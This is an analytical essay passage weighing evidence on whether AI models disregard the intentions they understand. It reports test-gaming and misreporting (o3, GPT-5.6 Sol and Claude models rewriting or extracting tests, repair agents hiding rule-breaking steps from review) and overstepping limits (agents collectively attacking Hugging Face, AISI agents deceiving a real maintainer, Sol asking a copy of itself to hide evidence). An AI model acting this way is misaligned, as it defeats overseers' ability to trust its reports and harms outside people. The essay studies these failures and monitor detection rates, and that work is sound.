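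METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. It also wasn't mistaken about its situation, so it was disregarding the user's intention.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. If its answers were accurate, those cases are misunderstandings. In another task, models often used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule. In a programming contest, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere it could access and wrote code to read them. The answers weren't there, but this mistake is like the thief's belief about the camera.

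METR also tried to make the user's wishes clearer by adding a sentence or two to o3's instructions for one task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
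| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, 80 and 70 per cent differ by only two runs, so the table can't show that any of the additions helped. But if o3 cheated only because the instructions left it unclear whether shortcuts were allowed, a request not to cheat should have stopped it.

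METR considers the more innocent explanation that models may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The Alzheimer's version makes this less likely, although METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell the story was contrived. People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

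### Tests that contradict the task

Somebody had to judge which of o3's solutions were cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It took programming tasks with a written description and automatic tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the correct result was 2, a test might require 3. The instructions gave the description priority, so a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

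Some tasks were repairs to real software, and others were shorter contest problems. When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the contest problems. When two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54 per cent of the repair tasks. In one of these, it satisfied both tests by creating an object that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote a test despite instructions in capital letters not to.

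On the contest problems with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the problems under loose instructions, but on only 1 per cent under the strictest instructions, which told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

The loosest version asked models to both follow the description and pass every test, which was impossible. A model that chose the tests may have misjudged which its user cared about more, so those cases are undetermined. The strict version leaves much less room for that mistake. Zhong and colleagues used a similarly strict version for the repair tasks, so most of GPT-5's cheating there looks like disregard for the user's intentions.

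Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run, instead of submitting more attempts. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So GPT-5 went against its instructions much less often when it had an easy way to stop than when it had to keep trying.

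This may also explain why o3 cheated despite METR's requests. "Please do not cheat" rules out one way of getting a high score without explicitly permitting the model to give up. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* did permit it, but o3 still cheated on a third of the contest problems with those instructions, so not having permission to give up can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

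In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They trained models on programming tasks with loopholes, using the same general kind of training that Anthropic uses for its products. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also tried to sabotage safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims. According to Rogero, training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

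The Anthropic researchers then told models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still learned to cheat, but they didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny found the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, repeating each kind of training five times. They then averaged its scores on ten measures of misbehaviour. One of these was whether it would invent a legal violation by a colleague in order to gain more influence for itself. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. (Another team, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.)

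The models cheated with or without permission, so the difference in their other behaviour came from what the instructions said about the cheating. This is hard to explain if a model has no grasp of what its makers want. The makers' wishes did affect the outcome, but in a way that P3 doesn't predict. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for doing what it knows is unwanted becomes more willing to do unwanted things in general. Rogero says that inoculation has gaps and that researchers don't yet understand well why it works.

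It is hard to tell whether the cheating went against intentions the models understood, because the instructions in these experiments hinted at the loopholes. A model could reasonably have taken the hints as an invitation to use them.

### A model that cheated too much to measure

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Counting every cheat as a failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding cheats gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

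In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that would reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its safety report on the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

OpenAI also told METR that Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A system has little reason to conceal something it believes its makers would welcome, so these attempts look like disregard for intentions it understood. METR doesn't report asking Sol the question it had asked o3, and it notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It is therefore unclear whether most of Sol's cheating also shows such disregard.

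### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a particular program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Their makers hadn't realised that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

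Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But the agents believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

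The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. They could have received full marks just by submitting them. This mistake explains why they went to so much trouble, but it doesn't excuse the attack, which OpenAI wouldn't have wanted even if the scorer had worked as the agents believed.

They also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that hacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task. This is the clearest case of disregard outside a laboratory exercise, because the agents considered what the user wanted, understood it correctly and continued the attack.

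A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and checked with the group first. A third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the second agent obeyed. So an agent's sense of what was acceptable could change its behaviour, though Wijk and colleagues found that this rarely limited what the agents did. None of the agents alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

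The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never joined the message board, though many may not have found it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it.

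Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Security restricts what an agent can access, but these agents understood the limits of their task and decided to ignore them.

### Targets that may not have seemed real

Other incidents that summer are harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking evaluation 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Scientific American, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything.

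In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept code, but he rejected it. The institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". That wording leaves open whether the agents thought the targets were real. Most of the people and companies in a hacking exercise are invented. If the agent believed the maintainer was invented too, it may have thought deceiving him was part of the exercise, but if it knew he was real, it disregarded what its testers wanted. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’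 during cyber testing* reports that the institute asked for "caution and nuance". Neither model was on sale in the form the institute tested.

The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" and applies the label to the institute's cases in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The label is a good description of a system that pursues its assigned goal by unwelcome means, but it applies whether or not the system knew they were unwelcome.

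Anthropic's own tests raise the same question. In July 2026 the Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models may have mistaken the organisations for simulated targets. If so, they misunderstood their situation, and the people who set up the evaluations were largely to blame.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Without the model's reasoning, nobody can say whether it misjudged the scope or ignored it. But OpenAI tested the model and held it back, as Pinker expects sensible engineers to do.

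| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia software | Misunderstanding | It had no notion of what doctors wanted |
| o3 on the fast calculation | Disregard | It said that its plan went against the user's intention |
| o3 where it defended its cheating | Misunderstanding, if its answers were accurate | It said that the user wanted this |
| Impossible tests, loose instructions | Undetermined | The user's priority was unclear |
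| Impossible tests, strict instructions | Mostly disregard | The instructions covered flawed tests |
| Models that researchers trained to cheat | Undetermined | The instructions hinted at the loopholes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Undetermined, except for the concealment | Nobody reported asking it what the user wanted |
| Hugging Face attack | Disregard | Agents wrote that it was out of scope |
| AISI's 19 actions | Undetermined | Agents may have thought the targets were invented |
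| Anthropic's incorrectly set up tests | Undetermined | The same doubt applies |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Undetermined | Its reasoning isn't public |

### How often systems do what people meant

Most of these cases come from people who were looking for failures, often in conditions that make failure likely. Across a broad set of software tasks, METR found that o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs, though it may have missed some cheating. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 eventually cheated in every run. In the research tasks, the models could read the whole scoring program, which may have prompted them to cheat.

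The rate can also be high for newer models. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. A single figure for how often a model disregards its users would mean very little, because the rate depends mostly on whether the task offers a shortcut and whether it can be completed honestly.

Everyday use is a better guide to what most people experience. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions for two kinds of misconduct by AI agents: exaggerating how well a task had gone and weakening the checks on their work. Rogero reports that it found a lot of both, but that fewer than 2 per cent of the sessions contained something flagrant or highly consequential. At 2 per cent, a programmer with ten sessions a week would meet a serious case about once in fifty sessions, or every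 five weeks, which is too often for comfort.

Other results favour the critics. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents with full instructions nearly always obeyed the restrictions. Even in the AISI evaluation, 112 of the 122 runs included no unsanctioned action. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and rates the risk from its misalignment as "low". A company has an interest in rating its own product favourably, but it also knows things about the model that outsiders can't check. A model could also cheat a fair amount in minor ways and still pose a low risk of serious harm.

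P3 is a fairly accurate description of what current systems usually do when the request is clear and the task is possible, but it is false as a universal rule.

### Whether developers can train the failures away

A critic who treats P3 as an engineering forecast can accept these failures and expect developers to fix them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide good evidence for that view in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and reward hacking.

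Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, used it to train the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on three to five tests and tried again. The main score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a test result from 60 per cent to 80 counted as half. The researchers took the geometric mean across tests, so a method that improved two tests but left a third unchanged scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

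For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the originals in most of a further set of trials, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the result didn't generalise.

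Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The experiment shows that developers can substantially reduce a fault once they have good tests for it. This is harder when nobody has thought of the fault, or when people can't tell a good result from a bad one. Most of the models were also far smaller than those in the incidents. In separate runs, however, the agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In an early trial with an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, about 2,400 training examples brought its scores on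 the ten faults close to those of the released model.

The agents doing the repairs themselves sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data that imitated the tests. A few hid a step that broke the rules so that their method would pass an automatic review. Their briefing had stated the rules, so the concealment looks like disregard for them. Still, an employer would probably be satisfied with so little cheating by staff, unless those staff also designed the anti-cheating measures.

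### What a model's words show

Much of the evidence for disregard consists of what models say, so it matters whether their words reflect what guided them. o3 had already made its plan when it told METR that the plan went against the user's intention. Its answer shows that it could judge the plan correctly when asked, but not that it had considered the question beforehand. *SimpleToM* found that a model can reliably identify a fact and still not use it. If that happened with o3, "negligence" describes its behavior better than "defiance". P3 fails either way, because o3 didn't act on what it understood.

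Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, which is why the Hugging Face case is so strong. But it can be difficult to interpret. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. The models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which they may have believed or may have been using as an excuse.

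Zhong and colleagues describe a case of this sort, in which Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop a program from relying on outdated names for its settings. Claude saw that an altered test expected an outdated name to take priority, and it wrote code that passed the test. It justified the code by saying it kept the program compatible with older versions. A second AI, which was checking for cheating, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

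Models can also learn to say the right things without behaving as expected. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model advance permission to cheat by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The same message had prevented the wider misbehaviour when it was part of the instructions. Jose and Stastny tested only one model at one scale, but their result is a reason to distrust what models say in interviews, including promises never to cheat.

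A better approach is to see which facts change a model's behaviour. Rogero describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the automatic grader each preferred. When the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training went on. Likewise, only information about pleasure changed the imaginary pleasure maximiser's choice. The experiment doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, and it is some of the most direct evidence against P3. However, it concerns a model from 2025, and rival developers may train theirs differently.

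### Whether more capable systems do this less

If models disregarded people's intentions because of limited intelligence, they should do so less as they improve. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero reports that Cursor, a maker of programming software, also found more cheating in stronger models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a third set of tests, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The exceptions suggest that a developer's training methods matter at least as much as a model's general ability.

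These comparisons also don't separate willingness to cheat from opportunity. A weak model that never finds a loophole will look honest. A stronger one may be no more willing to cheat but have many more chances, and developers will give it harder work. Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was *easy*, perhaps because cheating in a large and complicated program also takes skill. Both could be true if models cheat most on tasks that are hard to do honestly but easy to cheat on.

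A fall in detected cheating might not mean that models had become more honest. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It says that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour would count clearly in developers' favour. They therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on catching models misbehaving, and METR thinks that getting it would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

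Detection also becomes harder as the work gets more complicated. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short contest problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on repairs to real software. If a model cheated 100 times in each setting, and a monitor caught 88 cases in the first and 50 in the second, the model would look much more honest on the harder work even though it cheated equally often.
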